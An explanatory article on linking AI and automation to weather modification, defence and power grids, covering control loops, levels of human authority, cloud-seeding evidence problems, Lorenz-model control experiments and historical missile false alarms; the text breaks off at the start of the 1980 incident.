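# Connecting AI systems to weather control, defence and other critical infrastructure: historical warnings and design problems

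## What does it mean to connect an AI system to weather control or defence?

Critical infrastructure is the systems that a society constantly depends on, such as power, water, transport, communications and defence. Computers have helped to run parts of it since the 1950s. More recently, operators have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI), which in most of these uses means software that has learned from data to recognise or predict something, such as a fault on a power line, the track of a missile or rain from a cloud. Connecting an AI system to infrastructure means giving its output some influence over what physical equipment does. That influence can be slight, as when a program colours a map for a forecaster to read, or complete, as when a program opens a circuit breaker and the engineers on duty find out afterwards.

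Weather belongs in the same discussion because people deliberately intervene in it with machinery. US law defines weather modification as any activity that aims to artificially change the composition, behaviour or dynamics of the atmosphere. According to *Weather Modification* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, this definition includes both cloud seeding, which tries to get more rain or snow out of local clouds, and solar geoengineering, which would cool a region or the whole planet by reflecting sunlight. Cloud seeding is far more common.

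### The control loop

Engineers call this kind of connection a control loop, which measures a system, estimates its state, chooses an action, carries it out, and measures again. A cloud-seeding flight goes through every step. Gulf News' *Why smarter cloud seeding is key to the UAE’s long-term water security* describes the procedure in the United Arab Emirates, which flew about 80 such missions in the first part of 2026.

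The loop begins with sensors. Radar scans the sky continuously, supplemented by satellites, ground stations and cameras at 26 sites. Forecasters need to know whether a particular cloud holds water that a small intervention would bring down, but none of these instruments measures this, so they estimate it from the readings. Meteorologists then choose a promising cloud, and an aircraft circles it to study its structure before the decision on where and when to act. The actuator, the part of a loop that changes the physical world, is a flare on the aircraft. It burns for a few minutes and releases salt crystals into the rising air, where they help small droplets grow into drops heavy enough to fall. A plane typically carries 48 flares on a three-hour flight. Radar and rain gauges then take new readings of the physical system, the cloud, and the loop starts again.

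Cloud seeding gives poor feedback on its own effects. A thermostat's next reading shows within minutes whether the heating has warmed the room. After a seeding flight, gauges show how much rain fell, but nobody knows how much would have fallen anyway. Khaleej Times' *Can drones make rain in UAE?* (2026) lists this difficulty among the problems behind the UAE's newest research programme. Even for the best understood kind of seeding, over mountains in winter, estimates of the extra precipitation range from 0 to 20 per cent, according to GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024). So a person choosing which cloud to seed next learns rather little from the last one, and so would a program.

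AI can take over any of the steps. One program can estimate conditions by classifying radar images, another can decide where to fly, and a drone can replace the aircraft. Errors in earlier steps affect later ones, so even a perfect planner will send the plane to the wrong place if it has a bad estimate of the cloud.

The far end of a loop usually runs on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Examples include the controller that opens a valve in a waterworks and the relay that trips a breaker when the current climbs too high. At this point, software output turns into physical movement. An AI system on an office network can mislead the engineer who reads its reports, but if it also has permission to send commands to the valve controller, it can flood a street even when no one is misled.

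### Four levels of authority

How much harm a fault in the loop can do depends heavily on how much the software may do before a person steps in. Four levels cover most cases. A system may inform, showing people an estimate and leaving them to decide and act. It may recommend an action, which happens only if somebody approves it. It may act unless vetoed, going ahead if nobody objects in time. Or it may act alone. Strictly, having a human in the loop means that no action happens until a person approves it, which is true only of systems that inform or recommend.

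Suppose that a program scores clouds for seeding, and its only fault is that it gives high scores to storms that are about to flood the valley below. (US states commonly require seeding to stop under certain conditions, which GAO says include snowpack and flood forecasts.) At the "inform" level, the program highlights the storm on a screen, and a forecaster who has also read the flood warning ignores it. At "recommend", the screen shows a cloud, a time and a flight path with a button to approve them, and the forecaster now needs a reason to say no. At "act unless vetoed", the aircraft leaves in ten minutes unless somebody stops it, so it takes off if the forecaster is busy or the telephone line is dead. At the previous levels, either problem would have kept it on the ground. At "act alone", a drone seeds the storm and the forecaster learns about it afterwards from a log.

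Some invented numbers make this more exact. Let the program handle N clouds in a season and misjudge a fraction p of them, and let people catch a fraction c of the misjudgements before a flare burns. The number of wrong releases is then

N × p × (1 − c).

The same program, with the same error rate, can cause different numbers of wrong releases depending on how people check it and how often it is used. If it misjudges 2 per cent of clouds, it makes 10 errors in 500. One wrong release remains if people catch nine in ten errors, five if they have ten minutes to object and catch half, and all ten if nobody checks. An operator who no longer needs a forecaster for each flight will probably also fly more, and without checks, 5,000 clouds would mean 100 wrong releases.

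The value of c also changes as the level rises. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. They advised care partly because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A forecaster who used to read clouds and now reads alerts has a different job, so how often they caught mistakes before is a poor guide to how often they will catch them now.

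Authority is also given function by function, so one machine can have several levels of authority at once. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, likewise defines automation by function, as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The first large computer network for air defence is an example of a system with mixed levels of authority.

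The SAGE air-defence network and the idea of computer weather control both have their origins in the few years after the Second World War. In January 1946, the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Vladimir Zworykin took to the US Weather Bureau a plan for computer forecasting that might lead to control of the weather. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already working on Whirlwind, a computer that had begun as a flight simulator. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the US Air Force wanted to track bombers across a continent, and Whirlwind became the prototype for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Its first centre went into service in 1958 and its last ones closed in the 1980s. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to the centres, where a computer combined them into tracks. Officers at screens judged which tracks were hostile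 and assigned fighters or missiles to them, and the computer then worked out the course to intercept. It could also steer some fighters by sending radio commands straight to the autopilot, unless the pilot took over.

### What separates these uses from ordinary software

Plenty of ordinary automatic software fails, but when a weather, defence or power system fails, more depends on it, events move faster and are harder to undo, and there is no second attempt.

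An action can be irreversible and still allow a second attempt. A cloud-seeding crew cannot recover the salt from a burnt flare, but it can fly again the next day and do better. Developers of ordinary software rely on second attempts. They release a program, collect crash reports and fix what broke, which works as long as the harm from each failure is small enough to tolerate. Nobody can improve a nuclear launch decision this way, and a project to cool the planet would have only one atmosphere to practise on.

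Cloud seeding today has little of any of these features. The US seeding company Rainmaker produces less than a tenth of an inch of precipitation at a time, over hundreds of miles, according to its founder, Augustus Doricko, in ABC News' *Drones hold secret to producing more rain, engineers say* (2026). The power grid has great scale and speed. AI is helping to create a grid that runs by the second, much faster than human operators can respond, according to RAND, a US research institute. But engineers can usually restart a grid after a blackout and study what went wrong. Nuclear weapons combine all four features, which is why they dominate the literature even though AI has little formal authority over them.

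### AI in these loops in late 2026

In cloud seeding, AI mostly provides information. Gulf News reports that the Emirates are developing programs to read cloud conditions in real time and pinpoint when to seed, which would move AI from providing information to recommending action. In November 2026, the country's rain-enhancement programme invited proposals for drones that would identify suitable clouds, take measurements and deliver the particles, possibly in coordinated groups. Such a drone could act alone, but it remains a research aim. Khaleej Times reports that the programme has a budget of $3 million for up to five projects and expects to announce the winners in January 2028.

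Drones already seed clouds in the United States. Rainmaker spent the summer of 2026 flying quadcopters into clouds from Alaska's Kenai Peninsula. National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026) describes about a dozen employees running the experiment from a remote cabin with its own radars. The company has also built weather models for seeding. Replacing an aeroplane with a drone changes the actuator but need not change who picks the cloud. Because a crew is on site, the software's level seems most likely to be "inform" or "recommend".

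Military use is much larger. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a US government platform developed by Palantir, as combining intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that users can identify targets and weigh possible responses in one interface. This puts Maven at the "recommend" level. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran in 2026, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when (Arab News, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*). A former deputy defence minister said that AI in Ukraine went through more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month to find targets and map them. Mapping targets is closer to informing, although it can lead to a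 strike.

The figures from Iran give some idea of how much a system can do when its role is to "recommend". *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Pentagon officials' claims that the user base doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September, and that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials claim more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, about one every three minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Still, Cooper said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and approval at that pace may be a much weaker check than approval after an afternoon's work.

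The publicly described uses of AI for nuclear weapons are at a lower level, "inform". Nuclear command and control means the sensors, communications, people and procedures by which a state orders the use of its weapons or holds them back. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that US early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to add AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were for the time being a lower priority for AI at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

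Isabelle Williams does not find this very reassuring. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she argues that AI is already entering the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and that it is unclear what human control means if leaders need AI assessments just to keep up. Both accounts can be true, because a defence ministry can give nuclear AI a low priority while its general intelligence software still shapes what a president hears in a crisis.

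AI acts alone most plainly in the electricity sector. RAND reports that by 2025 grid operators had started using it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that two other uses had begun to come online. One automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. The other shifts demand to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until evening. No person approves each change. The AI controls little more than the thermostat in any one building, but its combined control over many buildings is considerable. When RAND researchers modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating control more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent.

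Nobody has publicly reported an AI system that controls the weather on a large scale, or one that has authority to launch nuclear weapons. The lack of reports is weaker evidence in the nuclear case, because states keep the workings of their nuclear forces secret, while a large weather intervention would be hard to hide. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes that principle as the basis for newer proposals.

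There is no such system to study, so the evidence has to come from past automation, simulation, experiment and present use. Past automation, from SAGE onward, includes real accidents with real stakes, mostly in machines that followed rules a programmer had written. Simulation lets researchers study situations that nobody would dare to set up. In thousands of simulated runs of a power grid, RAND researchers found that performance declined once a critical mass of operators used AI, because the operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. Whether a real grid would do the same depends on how accurate the model is. In an experiment, researchers intervene on purpose and record the result, as atmospheric scientists did in 2017 when they seeded winter clouds in Idaho and observed ice crystals forming. Present use is the most direct evidence but often the hardest to check, since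 the figures tend to come from the people who run or sell the system. The count of 13,000 targets in 38 days measures pace, but not how many were the right targets.

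## Can an automatic system control the weather?

On 9 January 1946, Zworykin and von Neumann presented the US Weather Bureau with a plan to forecast the weather by computer and use the forecasts to change it. Zworykin, of the Radio Corporation of America, had written it up the previous October. As the historian James Fleming (2012) describes it in *Will Geoengineering Bring Security and Peace?*, a perfectly accurate machine would calculate how the atmosphere would develop and find the times and places where a growing storm was still sensitive to interference. A rapid-deployment force would then pour oil on the sea there, or use giant flame throwers or even atomic bombs. In this control loop, the computer would do the estimating and choosing, and the force would be the actuator.

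The Bureau's chief, Francis Reichelderfer, heard the proposal with his senior staff and several military meteorologists. According to The Weather Guys' *When was the use of computers for weather prediction first considered?* (2021), the original purpose of computer forecasting was to work out where nuclear explosions might alter the weather when a destructive storm was approaching, and forecasting for its own sake came second.

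*"On the Possibilities of Climate Control" in 1962* (Fleming, 2007) quotes von Neumann's statement of the hope: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." A process is stable if small differences die away, so rough measurements are enough to forecast it. In an unstable process, small differences grow. This makes forecasting hard, but it also means that a small push in the right place can have a large effect, which von Neumann was counting on for control.

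Meteorologists were much less sure. The historian Kristine Harper (2017), in *Make It Rain*, describes a wide gap in the early 1950s between them and a few famous outsiders, including von Neumann, Zworykin and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Irving Langmuir. The outsiders thought that control only needed laboratory time and money. The meteorologists still found it difficult to make a good forecast 36 hours ahead. One of them, Sverre Petterssen, held that no chemist, physicist or mathematician could judge how the atmosphere would react to interference without having lived with meteorology. (His remark opens the abstract of a University of Maryland lecture on the history of climate control.)

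### Two different warnings

In 1955 von Neumann, by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, published a warning about climate control, *Can We Survive Technology?*, in *Fortune* magazine. Fleming says that von Neumann had changed his opinion, but the essay supports a narrower reading, because he was still confident that control would work. He expected intervention in the atmosphere and climate within a few decades, at a cost comparable to that of building the railways. People might, for example, spread thin layers of dark material over ice so that it absorbed more sunlight and melted. The main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail, which he thought science would soon be able to do.

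John von Neumann had come to fear that weather control would succeed. Measures in one temperate region might critically affect another a quarter of the way around the globe, so every country would have a stake in what others did to their weather. The knowledge needed for useful control would also serve for climatic warfare, which a treaty has since banned. He did not think prohibition would work, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. He thought the only possible safety was relative and lay in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment". That advice assumes people can see from one day to the next what their last intervention did.

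Harry Wexler, the head of research at the Weather Bureau and a close associate of von Neumann, had the opposite worry, that people would intervene before they could predict the result. In 1958 he asked for the full resources of computer forecasting to be used on any large scheme first, to avoid "the cure being worse than the ailment". In lectures in early 1962 he estimated the effects of several schemes, and Fleming found these estimates in Wexler's papers. Ten hydrogen bombs in the Arctic Ocean would throw up a cloud of ice crystals and warm the world by 1.7°C. A ring of dust in orbit would cool it by 1.2°C. About 100,000 tons of bromine would destroy all the ozone over the polar regions.

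The ozone figure is so small because bromine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules without being used up. Wexler also feared that rocket exhaust might damage the ozone layer by accident. He died that August before he could publish, and other scientists did not publish the idea until 1974. Such an important mechanism stayed out of the literature for another twelve years, so the designers of a climate-control scheme could easily miss one like it. In Wexler's view, such schemes would remain "interesting hypothetical exercises" until somebody could assess their consequences in advance.

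### Small pushes and small errors

The mathematics of both the hope and the difficulty fits into a very small model. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations for a layer of air heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the speed and direction in which the air turns over, y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking air, and z measures how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. The left-hand sides are the rates at which x, y and z change. With the standard values σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the three numbers never settle down and never repeat. If you plot them in three dimensions, they trace a shape like a butterfly, with x positive in one wing and negative in the other. The state circles in one wing for a while and then crosses to the other, at irregular intervals. A crossing can stand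 for a change in the weather, say from a dry spell to a stormy one.

The model is chaotic, so two states that start close together drift apart, and the gap between them roughly doubles, on average, with each circuit of a wing. People usually cite this "butterfly effect" as a reason that long forecasts are hopeless. It also suggests that a very small push, made early enough, could prevent a crossing from one wing to the other.

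But the same growth applies to mistakes. Suppose that the estimate of the present state is wrong by an amount ε, and that small differences grow by a factor G before the crossing. The forecast will then be wrong by Gε. A single push of size p, made now, will move the later state by Gp. If it takes a shift of size L to prevent the crossing, the push has to be at least L/G. That looks encouraging, because with a long enough wait G becomes huge and the push can be tiny. However, the forecast is only worth acting on if its own error is smaller than L, so G has to be less than L/ε. Putting the two conditions together gives

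p > ε.

So waiting longer doesn't help. A single push has to be larger than the error in the estimate, however chaotic the system is. This argument is rough, because pushes and errors grow faster in some directions than in others, but it shows that a controller using small pushes needs to push repeatedly and measure again in between.

### Steering the Lorenz model

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested a controller of this kind. They ran Lorenz's equations once to play the part of nature and gave a separate control program the job of keeping nature in one wing. The program never saw the true values of x, y and z. It worked as follows:

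1. Every 8 time steps, about a tenth of a circuit, the program receives measurements with random errors (their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4). It combines them with its previous forecast, using a statistical method called an ensemble Kalman filter. The result is three slightly different estimates of the present state, all equally plausible. Their typical error is 0.32.
2. It runs each estimate forward by about four circuits. This is an ensemble forecast, a set of forecasts whose disagreements show how uncertain the future is.
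3. If none of the three forecasts crosses to the other wing, it does nothing until the next measurements.
4. If at least one crosses, the program takes one forecast that crosses and one that stays. (If all three cross, it looks for one that stays among its earlier forecasts.) The difference between the two shows the direction in which a small change decides the outcome. The program pushes nature along that line in each of the next seven steps, with a push of fixed length D.
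5. New measurements arrive and the cycle starts again.

For each setting, Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs from different starting points. A run counted as a success only if nature stayed in its wing for all 8,000 steps, which is more than 100 circuits. The table gives the results for pushes on all three variables.

| Length of each push (D) | As a share of the typical measurement error | Successes out of 40, measuring x, y and z | Successes out of 40, measuring only x |
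|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 39 | 40 |
| 0.04 | 2.8% | 37 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 39 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 33 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 33 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 29 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 28% | 20 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 21 | 36 |

Pushes of 0.03 worked almost every time, although they are a tenth the size of the error in the estimate. The single-push argument does not rule this out, because the program pushes seven times per cycle and can continue for many cycles. Seven pushes of 0.05 add up to 0.35, about the size of the estimation error. Miyoshi and Sun also found that pushes that did not prevent a crossing by themselves were important because their effects accumulated.

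The direction of the pushes mattered a great deal, and random directions were ineffective. Control rarely worked with forecasts shorter than 2.5 circuits, probably because a crossing takes about 2.3 circuits to develop. Larger pushes were often worse than small ones. At D = 0.4, each push is nearly as big as the distance the state moves on its own in one step, so the controller disturbs the system more than it steers it.

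In the last column, where the program measures only x, its estimate of the state is nearly three times worse, yet it controls nature better. This is probably because its three estimates also lie further apart, so one of them is more likely to cross and set off the alarm. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports a repeat of the experiment that is consistent with this explanation. The method worked only after a step that artificially widened the spread between the forecasts. An ensemble that clusters too tightly gives no warning, even if each member is fairly accurate. The paper also proposes a different controller that does not need the widening.

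*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) followed up with a larger Lorenz model, which has 40 variables, and aimed to avoid extreme values. Small pushes again succeeded, even though the program could measure only part of the system. These are good results, but simulating a real storm takes far more than 40 variables. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) reviewed the first experiment and concluded that the idea needed much more realistic tests and that deflecting hurricanes was still far off.

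### From three variables to a rain cloud

In *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce simulated rainfall by 10 per cent at every point on the ground by changing the starting air temperature. They used SCALE-RM, a weather model for forecasting research, on a standard test case in which a bubble of warm air in the middle of a vertical slice of atmosphere, 20 km high, rises and produces rain.

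The team first needed to know which changes matter. They altered one cell of the slice by a small amount, ran the model, and recorded how much the rain changed at each point on the ground. Then they did the same for the next cell, through all 3,880 of them. Each run took four seconds, so the whole job took about four hours on an ordinary PC. The results form a table of sensitivities, S. If ΔX is a list of changes to the cells and ΔY is the resulting list of changes in the rain, then for small changes

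ΔY ≈ S ΔX.

Finding the smallest ΔX that gives the desired ΔY is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve reliably. Here it took a few seconds. The answer depends on how "smallest" is measured. Minimising the sum of the squared changes spreads small changes over many cells. If the software instead minimises the sum of their absolute sizes, it makes somewhat larger changes in only a few cells, which is closer to what a few aircraft could attempt.

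The table S is only an approximation, so the team tested the chosen changes in the full model. The resulting rainfall was close to the target. When they aimed for a 20 per cent reduction, rainfall still fell but missed the target by more. They also tried to lower only the heaviest rainfall by 10 per cent, which matters more for flood damage. This worked except in one case, where the rain slightly exceeded the limit. The team expects the approximation to hold only for short periods and small changes, before chaos makes it inaccurate.

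The software could change the temperature of any cell, but no actuator can do that. Miyoshi and Sun point out that real cloud seeding works only where the air already holds the right kind of water, and the place where a push would have the most effect may be in clear air. Computation is also a problem, because a global model with a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree has about a million columns of air, each with many layers, and testing them one cell at a time would take many millions of runs. Ohtsuka and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting models could help here because they run much faster than conventional ones. They also say that no study has yet controlled severe weather in the real world.

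### The perfect-model objection

Both experiments have a more basic weakness because they are what meteorologists call perfect-model experiments. In Miyoshi and Sun's, nature and the forecasts follow the same equations with the same constants, so the only source of forecast error is uncertainty about the present state. Ohtsuka and colleagues tested their pushes in the same model they had used to calculate the sensitivities. A control method that fails with a perfect model will probably fail with an imperfect one too, but a success is much harder to interpret.

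The Lorenz model gives a rough idea of how much an imperfect forecasting model matters. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) imitates one by changing ρ from 28 to 28.14, an error of half a per cent in one constant. The forecast then drifts away from the truth even if it starts from exactly the right state. The error adds 0.14x to the rate of change of y in the second equation. Near the centre of a wing x is about 8.5, so the forecast of y goes wrong by about 0.012 in every time step, roughly a quarter of a push of 0.05. New measurements would correct part of this every eight steps, so a controller might well still work. But the success rates in the table don't show whether it would, and real weather models have more serious faults than one slightly wrong constant.

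Optimisation makes the problem worse because it searches a model for the biggest effect. If the model overestimates the effect of humidity in one layer of cloud, the search will tend to choose that layer, which makes the error part of the plan. In an ordinary forecast, a modelling error is just as likely to be somewhere that doesn't matter.

This is a particular concern for AI forecasting models, which learn from records of past weather instead of calculating from the laws of physics. They may do badly on storms unlike any in the records. A program could adjust the inputs to such a model until the forecast showed a cyclone turning out to sea. But the model has not learned from atmospheres that were deliberately altered in this way, so the program may only have found inputs that make it forecast wrongly. Image-recognition software has a similar well-known weakness, in which a change too small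 for a person to notice can make the software mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly.

A simple first check is to try the same pushes in a second model that works differently. If the cyclone no longer turns, the pushes probably worked only because of a fault in the first model. If it does turn, there is some reason to pursue the idea, although the two models may share a fault. The next step is to test it on real weather, and the record of such tests goes back to 1947.

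### How would anyone know that it had worked?

In a simulation, researchers can run the same weather twice, with and without a push. This let Miyoshi and Sun sort their interventions into three groups: pushes that prevented nature from crossing, pushes that failed to prevent it, and responses to false alarms, when nature was never going to cross. Small pushes on a false alarm did no harm, but with pushes larger than 0.2, the program did better if it left out the false alarms and the pushes that failed. They note that no real controller could do this, because it would have to know the future. In the real atmosphere, a false alarm looks the same as a success, because in both cases somebody intervened and the storm did not come.

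Project Cirrus had the reverse problem, an intervention followed by a disaster. In October 1947 General Electric and its military partners set out to seed a hurricane over the Atlantic. According to Fleming, aircraft dropped 80 pounds of dry ice into the heart of the storm and another 100 pounds into two towers of cloud. The scientists expected the hurricane to weaken and head out to sea. Instead it made a hairpin turn and struck the coast near Savannah, Georgia, killing one person and causing more than $23 million in damage. The organisers cancelled their press conference, and the records remained secret for thirty years.

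Fleming thinks that the seeding probably did not cause the turn. It's hard to be more certain, because there was no identical, unseeded hurricane to compare it with. This uncertainty also made it possible for Langmuir, who worked for General Electric, to keep arguing that people could redirect hurricanes, and to propose larger experiments in 1955 in the South Pacific, where fewer people lived.

Project Stormfury, which the Weather Bureau, the navy and the air force ran from 1962 to 1983, was more systematic. Its scientists theorised that seeding a hurricane with silver iodide might weaken it by freezing very cold liquid water just outside the ring of violent storms around the eye. The heat released would help a new, wider ring to form, and the strongest winds would drop, much as a spinning skater slows down by stretching out her arms. Crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days. On four of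 those days the winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent, which seemed to match the theory's prediction.

Better observations of unseeded hurricanes undermined the result. Aircraft found that these storms contained a lot of natural ice and very little of the cold liquid water that seeding needs. Many of them also formed a wider outer ring and weakened for a while on their own, so the fall in the winds was no longer evidence that seeding worked. The crews had measured the fall correctly, but for years they had not known enough about how hurricanes behave without seeding.

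Rainmaking on land raised similar doubts. *Climate Modification Schemes*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, describes large US field trials in the 1960s that always seemed close to proving something but never gave convincing results. In 1972 a government rainmaking operation in South Dakota preceded a disastrous flood, and a class-action lawsuit followed. The history also quotes a 1974 warning from someone who had worked in the field that natural processes may add to the effect of cloud seeding or counteract it, and that nobody may be able to tell which.

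The argument returned in July 2025, when floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people. Rainmaker, the company whose drones later flew in Alaska, had seeded clouds in the state two days earlier, and many people online blamed it. The company says the flight was more than 100 miles from the flooded area and involved two small clouds. Its founder says seeding yields less than a tenth of an inch of rain at a time, while parts of the flooded area had more than ten inches. The company has an interest in playing down its role, but its yield figure would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred for seeding to explain the flood.

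Arithmetic of that kind can rule out a very large effect. It can't establish a small one, and a small effect is all that cloud seeding promises. Suppose, with some invented numbers, that seeding adds 10 per cent to a cloud's rain, which is the middle of GAO's range for winter seeding over mountains. Suppose too that the rain from similar clouds naturally varies a lot, with a standard deviation as large as the average. If a crew seeds one cloud and leaves a similar one alone, the seeded cloud will give more rain only about 53 times in 100. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about

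16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² = 16 × (1 ÷ 0.1)² = 1,600

clouds in each group, or 3,200 altogether. A programme that had 80 chances to seed each year (the Emirates' count for the first part of 2026), and tossed a coin each time to decide whether to do it, would need forty years.

If a learning program chose the clouds, it would compare the rainfall after each flight with its forecast and adjust its selection rule. With this much natural variation, it would be adjusting almost entirely to chance. It might start to pick clouds near the coast more often because two of them happened to rain heavily. A controller can't correct itself if its effect can't be separated from natural variation, and more flights won't solve the problem unless the operator leaves some suitable clouds unseeded for comparison. A commercial operator has a reason not to do so, because the customer is paying for rain.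 The same test applies to Rainmaker's work in Alaska in 2026, since a count of flights, or of clouds that rained after a flight, doesn't show how much water the drones added.

It helps to measure a more direct effect of cloud seeding. In the 2017 Idaho experiment, scientists watched for ice crystals instead of waiting for a season's snowfall. A program could use such feedback to learn how to make ice in a cloud, perhaps within a single flight. To find out how much of that ice becomes extra snow on the right mountain, the operator still needs unseeded clouds for comparison.

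## How have automated warning and weapon systems failed?

It is hard to tell whether cloud seeding has worked, but we know a missile warning was false if nothing lands within about 30 minutes, the time an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. After a mistaken shot at an aircraft, investigators have the wreckage and often a computer log to compare. The records of these failures therefore show fairly precisely where in the control loop each one began.

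All the cases here involve older, rule-based automation. The warning computers had the lowest level of authority, "inform". Some of the weapons could fire by themselves.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The first American radar for detecting long-range missiles went into service at Thule, in Greenland, at the start of October 1960. On 5 October it picked up echoes from the moon, which the system misidentified as a possible missile attack. The usual explanation is that the computer miscalculated the moon's distance. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile at the edge of Thule's range, about 4,600 km away, would return in 0.03 seconds, while the moon's echo takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, so a computer that matches every echo to the latest pulse can place the moon a few thousand kilometres away.

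*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the system predicted no points of impact. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, both treated the alarm as false.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015) reports in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Both versions could be true, since officers can doubt a warning that a computer rates as almost certain. In the usual telling, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was at the United Nations in New York. The question was a good one because it sought information that radar could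 not provide. Slemon had perhaps 15 minutes to ask it, the minimum warning that Thule was meant to give.

According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, the Air Force had wanted a system that would reject meteors and atmospheric effects. It had also planned a second type of radar to reduce false alarms by following individual objects. To save money, it opened Thule without this tracking radar, which builders did not finish until July 1961. After the moon alarm, engineers improved the filtering of unwanted echoes.

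### Exercise data on live screens, 1979

By the late 1970s the United States also had satellites that detected the heat of a rocket motor. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call the combination of heat sensors and radar an important cross-check, because the two respond to different physical effects. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts, including those of NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis.

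Officers discussed suspicious signals in up to three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If a threat seemed possible, they brought in senior commanders for a threat assessment conference. If the threat persisted, the president joined a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater count 3,850 missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, about seven a day. Most were routine, and 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. Four alarms reached the second stage and none reached the third.

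The most convincing of the four came on 9 November 1979. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected no attack, but NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed its output into the live displays. Such simulations are meant to be realistic, and Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators saw the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

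Officers checked the warning against the direct sensor feeds. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, forwarded a report by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Jimmy Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies in less than a minute. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false within six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD was confident of this eight minutes after the test data appeared. Either delay would have used up much of the time available in a real attack, because missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive much sooner than those from the Soviet Union.

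Meanwhile, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown had a reason to give a reassuring account, though he also had the logs. Bomber crews started their engines during the alarms of the following June, so later accounts may have merged the incidents.

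Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but Hartinger (1980), a letter from NORAD's commander, says that investigators could not reproduce the fault after months of tests. The letter leaves open whether a person, a computer or both caused the failure. Brown had already told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence, a strong claim when nobody had fully explained the fault. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. This is a better remedy than the rules because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering them.

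### A faulty chip, 1980

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, although the sensors had again detected none.

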